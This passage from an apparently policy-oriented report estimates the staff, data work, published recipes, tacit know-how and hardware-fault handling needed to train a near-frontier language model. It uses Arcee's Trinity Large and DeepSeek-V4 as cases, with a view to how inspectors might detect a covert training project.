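The 33 days cover pretraining only. Arcee released a lightly post-trained version, Trinity-Large-Preview, in January 2026, and the full reasoning version, Trinity-Large-Thinking, on 1 April. The preview came about six months after the July 2025 decision, and the finished model more than eight months after it.

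### What the $20 million paid for

When the reasoning version came out, VentureBeat wrote that Arcee had committed $20 million to a single 33-day training run. Arcee's own account, which Lambert quotes, is that the money covered computing, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. Arcee's account is more plausible, because the 33-day run used about 1.6 million GPU-hours. If that run alone had cost $20 million, the price would have been more than $12 per GPU-hour, which is expensive even for new chips.

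The total also leaves out the revenue Arcee gave up. The researchers who trained its models also served its customers, so the firm largely stopped looking for revenue while it built Trinity. McQuade said that Arcee committed 65 to 70 per cent of its capital to the models. By VentureBeat's figures, the share was only about 40 per cent, or $20 million of the just under $50 million that Arcee had raised. McQuade may have been counting only the money still in the bank when the project started.

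The price of outside help also does not show how much labour went into it. DatologyAI, which prepared the training data, had a reason to do more work than Arcee paid for, because it presents Trinity as a customer success story on its website. Atkins told Lambert that a strong Trinity model was good for DatologyAI too.

### Who did the work

Atkins told Lambert that 13 people at Arcee worked on the model every day. That fits a June 2026 count in AI Engineer's *Local Models* of 30 employees, including 14 in research. Thirteen people working for six months contribute about six and a half person-years of labour.

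Sirovatka and colleagues name 29 people from Arcee, almost the entire company. Counting them all as training staff would give more than twice the real number.

Arcee's 13 authors were only part of the team. Another seven worked for Prime Intellect, which managed the clusters and wrote the software for the reinforcement-learning stage. Atkins called the partnership with DatologyAI "almost an extension of our own research team".

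DatologyAI says it generated the project's synthetic text on clusters that peaked at 2,048 H100s. That peak matched the number of GPUs used to train the model, though the H100s were an older type.

The team for Trinity Large therefore numbered between 20 and 50. The lower figure is Arcee's 13 people plus Prime Intellect's seven, and leaves out the data work. The upper figure adds all 30 people listed for DatologyAI, although some may have spent only a few weeks on the project. If all 50 are counted, suppliers employed 37 of them.

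Twelve of K2-V2's 23 core contributors worked on pretraining data. If Trinity needed a data group of about that size, its team was a little over 30 people. This estimate is rough because DatologyAI generated much more synthetic text than most developers do, but it is a better figure than 13.

Arcee could not have finished without other people who were not training the model and do not appear on any list. Data centre staff took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs, and firmware updates gradually reduced the recurring errors on the new B300s.

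These suppliers would know different amounts about a secret project. DatologyAI's staff worked on this model for several months, so in a covert project they would all be possible witnesses. The programmers who wrote TorchTitan, the free training package that Arcee modified, had no need to know that Trinity existed. DeepSeek's researchers weren't involved either, but the designs they published helped Arcee.

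Public datasets could replace some of the labour that Arcee bought. Lambert pointed out that a developer without a data partner could download the best fully open dataset, though he doubted that the result would be quite as good. Open datasets also still contain too few tokens. With public data, closer to 20 than 50 people would have to know about a project like Trinity, though the model would probably be somewhat worse. For inspectors, the availability of good public datasets therefore matters almost as much as that of skilled staff.

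### How good the model was

Arcee judged its pretraining against GLM-4.5 Base, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in July 2025. Atkins said the team targeted it when designing Trinity because Z.ai's later versions only added post-training to the same base. Sirovatka and colleagues report that Trinity's base model scored competitively with GLM-4.5 Base. So a team that had never pretrained a model this large roughly matched an established developer's base model about six months after its release.

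The finished models did less well. VentureBeat reported that early users found the January preview "underwhelming" for multi-step tasks. That month, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led a widely used index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with 51 points. The best open model scored 42, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

Post-training then improved Trinity a great deal. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* reports that the team fine-tuned the preview on 20 billion tokens of examples. Atkins told Lambert that the post-training dataset for Trinity Large had grown to 230 billion tokens, and the team also did much more reinforcement learning. Trinity's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 24 to 96 per cent in about two months.

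Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking* compares the finished model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and three Chinese open models, GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.7 and Kimi K2.5. On a simulated airline customer-service test, Trinity came first with 88 per cent, ahead of Opus 4.6 on 82. On PinchBench, a test of multi-step work with software tools, it came second to Opus 4.6, scoring 91.9 to its 93.3. It came last of the five on hard science questions, following instructions and repairing real software, where it got 63 per cent against 76 for Opus 4.6.

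Some publicity made these results look better than they were. VentureBeat treated Trinity's near-tie with Opus 4.6 on following instructions as a strength, but Trinity scored 52 per cent on that test and the three Chinese models scored 70 to 76. DatologyAI ranked Trinity second only to GLM-5 on a telecoms customer-service test, but Arcee's own table also puts Kimi K2.5 ahead of Trinity. In VentureBeat's comparison of American open models, OpenAI's older gpt-oss-120b, from the summer of 2025, scored higher than Trinity on both the science questions and the mathematics competition.

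Trinity ranks much lower in independent tests. *Trinity Large Thinking* (2026), from the testing company Vals AI, gives it 18 per cent on a combined index and ranks it 61st of 67 models. Vals AI ran the model through Arcee's own service, so a faulty set-up at an outside host can't explain the result.

Artificial Analysis' index can be used to estimate the lag in months. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives scores for the leading models at the end of April. Two weeks later, *Arcee AI* (2026), from the small review site Design for Online, listed Trinity-Large-Thinking's score on the index as 31.9.

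| Model | Developer | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | April 2026 | 54 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Xiaomi | April 2026 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 35 |
| **Trinity-Large-Thinking** | **Arcee AI** | **April 2026** | **32** |
| DeepSeek V3 (updated version) | DeepSeek | March 2025 | 22 |

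Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than Trinity on this index and came out 13 months earlier, so Trinity lagged by at least 13 months, well over the eight months that count as near-frontier here. This estimate depends on a second-hand score, and Design for Online does not give the version of the index, though Artificial Analysis changes its tests from time to time. Artificial Analysis' *Arcee AI* gives Trinity 11 points on version 4.3.2, which uses a different set of tests. Still, the Vals AI ranking also suggests that Trinity was far from the frontier.

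Atkins claimed that Trinity was "on many axes" the strongest open model from outside China, The Decoder reported. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super highest among open models from outside China. Gemma has 31 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Trinity's total.

Arcee showed that a team of 20 to 50 can complete a 400-billion-parameter run, but it did not produce a near-frontier model. A shortage of people may be one reason. Atkins told Lambert that the firm's reinforcement-learning system still needed a lot of work, and that the next step was to go from about ten training environments to a hundred. Building those environments takes labour. But Arcee was also short of money and cluster time, and any of these shortages could explain why it fell behind.

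### Larger teams, closer to the frontier

DeepSeek has come much closer to the frontier with a larger team, though its author lists also include non-technical staff. The list for DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 199 names. The list for DeepSeek-V3.2, a year later, has 262: 211 researchers and engineers, 27 data annotators, and 24 business and compliance staff. Of the 199 people on the V3 list, 47 appear on the V3.2 list as annotators or business staff, so about 150 probably did technical work on V3.

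DeepSeek released V4 Pro four months after V3.2, so the V3.2 list is a reasonable guide to the size of V4 Pro's team. The table compares DeepSeek's models with Trinity and Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's fully documented model. The V3 entry is for the updated version that Artificial Analysis scored.

| Model | Released | Training staff | Computing | Distance behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
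| Trinity-Large-Thinking | April 2026 | 20 to 50 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | At least 13 months |
| Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters) | 2025 | Up to 67 | 1,024 H100s for 47 days | Not near-frontier |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | About 150 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 13 index points in April 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 210 | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 months |

The developers with larger teams came closer to the frontier, but they also had more computing power. V4 Pro's team had at least four times as many technical staff as Trinity's, and the model took about seven times as much computation to train. Four models are not enough to tell whether the staff or the computation made the difference. Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, which scored slightly above V4 Pro, are also much larger than Trinity. Each has a trillion parameters, of which Kimi uses 32 billion for each token and MiMo uses 42 billion,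 compared with Trinity's 13 billion.

DeepSeek's headcount probably overstates the number of people needed to train one model, because its researchers also develop new methods, several of which Arcee used. A state that followed published designs might train a model like V4 Pro with fewer people, though none of the teams in the table has done so.

The smallest teams relied heavily on other people's work. Arcee bought its data, the Olmo Hybrid team reused Olmo 3's, and both had another company's help with the cluster. A small headcount can therefore mean that a developer needed less work, or that it paid others to do it. A secret project is harder to find only in the first case, because paid suppliers can talk.

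Arcee's staff had also spent about two years fine-tuning open models for customers before they pretrained anything, and nearly half of the firm's employees worked in research. Prime Intellect and DatologyAI had experienced specialists as well. Trinity is therefore evidence about what 20 to 50 skilled people can do, and a government that recruited the same number of general software engineers should expect a slower start.

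### The runs that nobody hears about

A developer whose large run fails has little reason to publish a report with a list of authors. Known cases are therefore mostly successes, which makes small teams look more reliable than they are. Arcee could easily have been one of the unreported failures. It was spending a large part of its capital on a kind of run it had never attempted, and after the first attempts collapsed, it wrote that "we don't have infinite retries."

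One success is enough to show that something is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often similar teams would succeed. If five other firms of Arcee's size had tried the same thing and quietly given up, the success rate would be one in six, but the public record would be the same as it is now.

A low success rate would be less of an obstacle for a government than for a start-up. When a run collapses, the same people can start again, as Arcee's team did, so another attempt takes more computing and time but doesn't increase the number of people who know about the project. If each attempt independently had a one-in-six chance of success, a team would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, which would take less than five months at 33 days each. Arcee could not have paid for that many runs, but a state might be able to.

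The calculation is wrong if the same weakness causes every failed run. A team that can't diagnose an unstable run won't improve its odds by repeating it, and would need to recruit someone who can find the cause. Arcee's recovery is only partly reassuring. Its six changes together solved the problem, but Sirovatka and colleagues had no time to find out which ones were responsible, so another team could not be sure of repeating the success with a different design.

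A training run can also finish and still disappoint, as Trinity's did when the model scored below a closed model from the previous year. Most coverage of Trinity appeared around its release, when the available scores were mostly Arcee's own, and VentureBeat called it "a legitimate frontier contender". Someone collecting examples of successful small teams from the news would probably count it as near-frontier, and so underestimate how many people it takes to train a near-frontier model.

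Large teams also produce disappointing models, so a weak model from a small team does not prove that the team was too small. Meta credited 529 people on Llama 3, but its successor, Llama 4, had a mixed reception in April 2025, and Meta then largely withdrew from the leading group of open developers.

Commercial examples may also understate what small teams can do, because companies with few employees usually have little money and tend to train on small budgets. A government could give 30 specialists as much computing as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro. No team in the table had both so few people and so much computing. Trinity's 13-month lag may therefore be due more to Arcee's budget than to the size of its team.

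## What published recipes contain and what they leave out

Arcee needed only about two months to choose Trinity's architecture because other developers had published theirs. A smaller team would have to rely even more on published work, so the minimum team size depends partly on how complete that work is.

Some recipes are far more complete than others. Some developers release only the weights, which reveal little about the data or the steps that produced them. Others add a technical report with the architecture, many of the settings and an outline of the data, as DeepSeek did for V3 and V4. The most open developers also publish the code, the data and a record of the run, as the Allen Institute did when it released Olmo 3 with its training logs.

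SmolLM3, the 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face trained for its *Smol Training Playbook*, is also one of the more openly documented. The company published its settings for each stage of pretraining, including the exact share of each dataset, and described the main problems it had. Hugging Face's *Smol, multilingual, long-context reasoner* lists the datasets the company has released, including 50 billion tokens of mathematical text.

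The most complete recipes are for weaker models. Using the rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, SmolLM3 took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and DeepSeek V4 Pro took almost 50 times as much. Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for V4 Pro. None of these releases is both complete and near the frontier.

### Reading the DeepSeek-V4 report as a team would

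V4 Pro is the best test of how far a technical report can take a small team. CAISI put the model eight months behind the frontier, which only just counts as near-frontier in this report. The table lists the main decisions that Xu and colleagues describe and what a team copying the model would still have to work out.

| Decision | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Size and shape | 61 layers, each with 384 experts, of which six work on each token | Which of the many components the model really needs |
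| Learning rate | Peak of 2 × 10^-4, falling to a tenth of that | When the fall begins |
| Batch size | Up to 94.4 million tokens | The starting size and how fast it grows |
| Length of training texts | About 4,000 tokens, then 16,000, 64,000 and a million | How long to train at each length |
| Attention (how the model looks back at earlier text) | A full version first, then a cheaper one that skips most of the text | How long to use the full version |
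| Pretraining data | 33 trillion tokens, including web pages, code, mathematics and long documents | The sources, their proportions and the filtering rules |
| Reinforcement learning | The algorithm and the general method | The tasks, the scoring rules and how many of each |

The missing settings in the first five rows are a fairly small problem. Hugging Face describes DeepSeek experiments in which many combinations of learning rate and batch size worked almost equally well for a given model size and amount of computing. When Hugging Face varied its own batch size between 2 and 4 million tokens, the results hardly changed. A team could probably guess V4 Pro's starting batch size well enough.

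Copying the architecture is more awkward. Xu and colleagues kept many components they had already tested because this was safer than removing them, and they admit the result is relatively complex. A team copying the design can't tell which parts matter, so the cautious choice is to copy all of them, including new kinds of attention that need custom software. Details that Xu and colleagues don't mention follow DeepSeek-V3, and the post-training largely follows V3.2, so the team would have to piece the recipe together from several reports.

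The report also describes two remedies for loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training error that can ruin a run. One limits certain values inside the model to between –10 and 10, which is easy to copy. The other chooses each token's experts using a slightly older copy of the weights, but Xu and colleagues do not say how much older. They also say they do not fully understand why either remedy works, so a team whose run behaved differently would have little to guide it.

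### Data mixtures and practice tasks

The description of the data leaves out much more. Xu and colleagues name broad categories and say they removed templated and automatically generated web pages, but a team could not rebuild the dataset from this and would have to choose and test its own mixture.

Hugging Face's account shows what that involves. For its English web text, the company tried mixing two good datasets in five proportions, training a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each time. An even split was among the best. A published study recommended making 25 per cent of the training data code, but Hugging Face found only by running a trial that this advice did not carry over to its model, which did noticeably worse on English tests at that level. It cut the share to 10 per cent. In earlier projects, the company had also tried automatic methods of choosing a mixture, and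 they did no better than careful trials by hand.

These trials take more computing than labour. Each one used about 1 per cent as many tokens as the main run, and one person could start all five. But the method gets harder at V4 Pro's size. At a batch size of 94.4 million tokens, 100 billion tokens last only about 1,060 steps, and DeepSeek spent the first 2,000 steps of training its smaller V4 model raising the learning rate to its peak. The team would need longer trials, smaller batches or smaller models. Hugging Face warns that trials on models that are too small can point to the wrong mixture, so someone on the team has to judge which results to trust.

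The team could not just use SmolLM3's published mixture either. Hugging Face limited mathematics to 3 per cent of its first stage because it had only 54 billion tokens of mathematics data, and a larger share would have required more than five passes through them. At 3 per cent, a 33-trillion-token run would need about a trillion tokens of mathematics, or 18 passes. Earlier research suggests that so much repetition can harm a model. A larger run needs more data, and the published mixture does not specify what to add.

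The reinforcement-learning tasks are the other large gap. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. It used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. DeepSeek then trained one final model to imitate all the specialists by minimising

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · D(π ∥ πᵢ)

Here π is the final model's set of probabilities for the next token, πᵢ is specialist i's, D measures how far apart π and πᵢ are, and wᵢ is the weight given to specialist i. Xu and colleagues give this formula and explain how to compute it efficiently, but they do not publish the weights or the tasks used to train the specialists.

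DeepSeek's internal coding test illustrates how much labour it takes to write such tasks. More than 50 of its engineers contributed about 200 problems from their daily work, each with the original code, a working environment and a scoring guide. Only 30 problems remained after quality checks. They were used for testing rather than training, but training tasks need the same components, and a team of five would not have dozens of engineers to contribute them.

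Published costs also leave out most of this searching. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run. That figure excluded earlier research and trials of architectures, algorithms and data (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026). A team that copies the published architecture avoids much of the research behind it, but has to repeat a good part of the data work.

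### Know-how that papers do not carry

Some of what a team needs to know has never been written down. Hugging Face's engineers say that published reports only show what worked. One of them, Tunstall, says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper". Sociologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that people gain by doing and that written accounts do not convey.

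In the classic study, *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. Nobody he spoke to had built one from published information alone. Scientists who learned from a go-between also failed if the go-between had never built one. Even those helped by a successful builder usually needed long contact, and some still failed.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi came to a similar conclusion about a much larger technology in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American weapons designers and argued that the work depends on judgement that designers pass on to one another. If everyone stopped designing such weapons, that judgement would disappear as the designers retired, and a country starting again would have to reinvent part of the technology even if it had the documents.

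The same could happen under an agreement that stopped large training runs. The compute needed to match the last frontier models would fall each year, but so would the number of people with recent experience of training one. The effect would depend on how much of their know-how was in code or AI agents by then.

The Nth Country Experiment is the best-known evidence on the other side. In May 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. Three people took part, two at a time, and the experiment ended in April 1967 after about three person-years of work. The summary the American government later released is heavily blacked out, but it indicates that the laboratory's experts found the design credible.

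This result contradicts the other two studies less than it seems to. The physicists designed a weapon but did not have to make the material for it or build it, and much of the practical skill lies in those steps. They also had expert feedback. The participants later said that they described tests of parts of the design on paper and the laboratory sent back results. Collins's laser builders could test their own devices, but a failed test did not show what was wrong.

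Training a model resembles each case in some ways. A developer can publish the exact code and data, so a follower can copy far more than a laser builder could from a journal article, and can test ideas within hours. But a laser that does not work produces no beam, whereas a model with a fault in its training code usually still learns and only turns out worse than it should. A team therefore needs some idea of how good the model ought to be before it can notice the problem.

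### Five engineers and a full report

The claim that a public recipe lets a few people train a near-frontier model depends on four premises:

1. Someone has published a recipe for a near-frontier model.
2. The recipe is complete, or a team can fill the gaps through routine experiments.
3. Engineers who have never trained a large model can follow it.
4. Following it takes only a few people.

DeepSeek's report provides a near-frontier recipe, but only for a while. V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier when it came out. Arcee took more than eight months to go from deciding to train a model to finishing it. A team that started copying V4 Pro on its release day and took as long would finish at least 16 months behind an advancing frontier. The delay would not matter if an agreement had stopped the frontier from advancing.

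Published recipes are complete for most settings but not for the reinforcement-learning tasks, which take labour to create rather than trials to find. The data mixture is in between, since a team can search for a good one if it has enough computing power and knows how to interpret the results.

Suppose five able engineers who have never used more than 64 GPUs at once try to follow the full DeepSeek-V4 report with 2,000 H100s. They should probably begin with an open recipe. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 384 H100s in nearly a month, so 2,000 would take less than a week if the software ran as efficiently. The engineers could compare their scores with the published ones, or rerun part of Olmo 3 and check their progress against its logs. Like the Livermore physicists, they would be checking their work against the knowledge of people who already knew what the result should look like.

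They would lose that help when they moved on to a model of V4 Pro's size, because DeepSeek has not published the same kind of record. Hugging Face's team was experienced, but it still had to restart its run because a bug had given both halves of the split model the same random starting values. The loss was still falling and the test scores were still rising, so the engineers noticed only because they had saved checkpoints from an earlier, smaller model, which had done better at the same point in training. They had already tested almost every other part of the system, so they found and fixed the fault within a day. They expected that carrying on would have produced a model about as good as the old one at nearly twice the cost.

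In another case, the loss became noisier than usual, and the Hugging Face team recognised the pattern from a bug it had fixed years before, in which the software did not shuffle the training text properly. Five newcomers might have put the noise down to chance. The team also had a data-loading program that slowed down more the longer the planned run was. This problem had never appeared in short trials, so careful rehearsal might not have exposed it.

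The five engineers could therefore probably produce a working base model of moderate size from an open recipe, perhaps after several attempts. A near-frontier model is much less likely. Arcee, whose engineers had also started from 64 GPUs, did not produce one even with three practice models and two specialist partners. The five would lack a proven data mixture and the people to build reinforcement-learning tasks, and they could not tell from a low score which of these was to blame. Replacing one of the five with someone who had already led a large run would probably help more than adding several people with the same background as the others. No published experiment measures the difference, although Hugging Face says that teams learn this work by doing it and improve with every model they train.

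A team that copies a public recipe needs fewer people, but it still needs some to prepare data and tasks unless it can get these from public datasets or a stronger model's answers. The recipe makes a small team more plausible but doesn't show that five people are enough.

### Knowledge that leaks through people

A team can also fill the gaps in a recipe by talking to someone who knows the missing details. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied how AI companies could protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They held a workshop where 20 experts in AI and security rated how easily attackers of different abilities could obtain such insights.

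A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who give something away in casual conversation or a conference talk. These are judgements rather than counts of actual leaks, and they rest on the reasoning that some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in a phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

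They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had learned of the method before publication could have improved every model they trained afterwards, though they would not have gained a model. They also stress that a stolen recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. Stolen weights, by contrast, are immediately useful to anyone who can run them.

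This seems to conflict with Collins, whose laser builders needed long contact with an expert, but the two studies are mostly about different kinds of knowledge. A company's secret idea, such as which method finally stopped a run from collapsing, can be easy to explain once someone decides to talk. Recognising a bad loss curve takes practice, and nobody can teach it in a phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include both kinds in their definition, but their warning about casual conversation applies much better to secret ideas than to skill.

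A covert project missing a secret idea might need only one brief conversation to get it, which inspectors would be unlikely to notice. If the project lacked skill, it would need someone experienced in training large models to join or advise it for some time. That person would be another possible witness, and former colleagues might notice that they had stopped publishing or changed jobs without saying where.

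## Hardware faults and unstable training

Much of the skill that recipes leave out goes into keeping a run going. Thousands of GPUs rarely work for a month without something breaking, and when a failure stops the cluster, it sits idle until a person or software restarts it. If restarts require someone to be awake at all hours, a team of four is too small.

### Why large runs stop

In ordinary training, all the GPUs must finish a step before any can start the next. One broken GPU therefore stops the whole job, which usually has to restart from the last checkpoint. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during a 54-day period of training the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Meta also stopped the run 47 times on purpose, for maintenance or to change settings and data.

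*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The table sorts both lists into the same groups.

| Cause | Llama 3 (419 interruptions) | Later Meta job (678 interruptions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 17% | 23% |
| Other GPU faults | 45% | 9% |
| Network, including communication time-outs | 12% | 14% |
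| The server around the GPUs | 11% | 41% |
| Software | 13% | 7% |
| Silent data corruption | 1% | 5% |
| Unknown | None | 1% |

These shares are calculated from the counts. Meta's paper gives 30.1 per cent for its largest category, faulty GPUs, but its count of 148 is 35 per cent of the total of 419.

Faulty GPUs became less common after Meta fixed specific failure modes and removed misbehaving chips early. The server's share of failures grew partly because of PCIe devices, the cards and drives that plug into a server. A bug in the built-in software of some storage drives caused a number of those failures. Some faults recorded as PCIe faults were GPU faults, so the split between the two groups is approximate.

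Some faults slow a run without stopping it. A GPU at half speed holds up all the others without reporting an error. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examines a South Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s that trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. The operators could find slow servers only by noticing that one session ran more slowly than another. They kept suspect machines out of the run, and three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. Lablup also cites a study in which 59 per cent of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow components and finished about 35 per cent late on average.

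Silent data corruption is harder to find, because the chip returns a wrong number and keeps running. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In Meta's later job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or impossible numbers to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers identified the server that held them and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Meta then built a test that trains several times on a single server with identical data and arithmetic. Any difference between the resulting checkpoints means the server is faulty.

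A small check before a run can catch some faulty chips. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes training on 4,096 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Most hardware failures there came from damaged GPU memory, which did not always produce an error code, so the team ran large multiplications at every start-up to expose the damage.

### Interruptions grow with the number of GPUs

Suppose each GPU, together with its share of the server and network, causes an interruption once every m hours on average. If the faults are independent, a run on N GPUs will stop on average every

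M = m / N

hours. Llama 3's 54 days are 1,296 hours, so it stopped about every 3.1 hours. Multiplying by 16,384 GPUs gives m as roughly 51,000 hours, or nearly six years per GPU. A cluster of 2,048 GPUs is an eighth of the size, so at the same rate it would stop about every 25 hours. *MCCL* (2026) uses the same reasoning for network links. If each link lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 of them will see its first failure in less than half an hour.

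The rule ignores differences in reliability between clusters. Older records are available for Meta's OPT-175B and the open research model BLOOM. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones in two months. *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two GPU failures a week. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. The last column below converts each record to a cluster of 2,048 GPUs.

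| Run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Same rate on 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 3.5 to 7 days | 16 to 32 hours |
| OPT-175B | 992 | About 14 hours | 7 hours |
| Meta's 1,024-GPU jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 4 hours |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 25 hours |
| Solar Open | 480 | 56 hours | 13 hours |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 41 hours |
| Meta, largest scale | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 15 hours |

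The converted figures differ by a factor of ten, partly because the teams counted different things. BLOOM's covers only GPU failures, whereas some of Solar Open's stops were the operators' own decisions. But Meta's two recent figures are from the same company, and they do not fit the rule either. At the rate of the 32,000-GPU job, 100,000 GPUs should fail about every 50 minutes instead of every 18. (The conversion assumes eight GPUs per server.)

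One interruption a day is a fair middle estimate for 2,048 GPUs, but a team with an unreliable cluster might see several. Newer chips aren't necessarily more reliable. Solar Open's training run on B200s stopped about twice as often per GPU as Llama 3's on H100s, which are a generation older. OpenAI's engineers have said that failures are much more frequent when a chip generation is new, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of a recorded conversation.

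### How often to save

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost at each interruption, but training pauses briefly for each save. If a save takes δ and the team saves every T, the share of time lost is about

C = δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost, because an interruption comes on average halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

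T = √(2δM)

The Young/Daly interval is the time between checkpoint saves that minimises lost training time. On Solar Open's cluster, Lablup estimated that a save took 18 seconds and that the run stopped every 56.2 hours, so the best interval was 45 minutes. For most of the run, the team saved about every two and a quarter hours, losing 2.2 per cent of the training time, compared with 1.3 per cent at the best interval.

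If a run on 2,048 GPUs stops every 25 hours and each checkpoint takes 30 seconds to save, saving about every 39 minutes minimises the lost time, at 2.6 per cent of the run. Restarts add about 2 per cent at one interruption a day, based on the 33 minutes Solar Open needed on average to reload its checkpoint and data. A 33-day run like Trinity Large's would therefore lose roughly a day and a half in total, as long as every restart began at once.

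The formula assumes that faults arrive at random. Lablup found that real faults were not quite random, because operators tended to stop the run just after a save. The formula is still accurate enough to show that interruptions cause only small losses at this size. The losses become serious only on much larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that on 100,000 GPUs, recovery took up to 10 of the 18 minutes between failures, which left 44 per cent of the time for training. They raised this to 80 per cent by restarting only the group of GPUs that contained the fault while the rest kept running.

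### From interruptions to staff

Choosing the checkpoint interval takes an afternoon at most. The labour is in responding to each stop, which used to be largely manual. When Meta trained OPT-175B, its engineers restarted training by hand at least 35 times. Each time, they paused the run, tested the servers, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 servers in two months, in a cluster of about 124 if each server held eight GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) repeats an estimate that dealing with failures took up 56 per cent of the training time. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) counts more than 40 interruptions in two weeks of the logbook Meta published.

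*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers usually restarted failed runs themselves and took turns being on call. The Salamandra team also had to resubmit its training job after every interruption, according to *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025).

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168/40 = 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. If each person is away for seven weeks a year, it takes 4.9. A project that needed this coverage would have to add four or five people just to operate the cluster, more than the entire team in the earlier worked example.

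Automatic restart removes most of the need for a team member dedicated to hardware faults. A monitoring program detects that training has stopped, replaces the faulty server and reloads the last checkpoint. *HLAT* (2024), which describes a model trained on Amazon's own chips, reports that the system was running 78 per cent of the time in a trial without automatic recovery and 99 per cent in the main run with it. Meta's automation handled nearly all of Llama 3's interruptions, and only three in 54 days needed significant manual work.

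Solar Open's operators had much less success. Their system retried a failed job about every 11 minutes, but only four of its 12 series of retries got training going again. One series failed 30 times. Most of the failures were in software or network communication, which retrying could not fix. In another case, newly replaced hardware had no valid GPU licence, so there were too few servers for the job to start. People carried out 17 of the 21 recoveries that Lablup studied. The median stop lasted 3.3 hours when a person fixed it and 1.9 hours when the software did. Some manual recoveries took up to 53 hours because the fault came at night or on a weekend.

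The amount of human work therefore depends heavily on how good the automation is. A 33-day run on 2,048 GPUs would have about 32 interruptions at Llama 3's rate. The table estimates how many of those would need a person, based on the share that people handled on each earlier project.

| Automation as good as | Share handled by people | Callouts in 33 days |
|---|---|---|
| Salamandra | All | 32 |
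| Solar Open | 17 of 21 | 26 |
| OPT-175B | About a third | 11 |
| Llama 3 | 3 of 419 | None or one |

Meta's result is the hardest to copy, because the company wrote many of the tools itself. One of them finds the server that is holding up a stuck job. In Salpekar and colleagues' tests on about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, it identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time. A small team would depend on free software or its cloud provider for something similar. Sirovatka and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement for Trinity, with spare servers, quick restarts and an alert if no training step finished within three minutes. They do not say how many of those alerts needed a person to step in.

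Even fairly poor automation makes the seat unnecessary if the team can accept some delay. Suppose one engineer responds for 16 hours a day and sleeps for the other eight. A third of the faults will come during the night and wait four hours on average, which adds 80 minutes of idle time per fault. With 11 callouts, the run loses about 15 hours, or 2 per cent. With all 32, it loses 43 hours, or about 5 per cent. A month of nights without relief is too much for one person, but two people taking turns could manage it alongside their other work.

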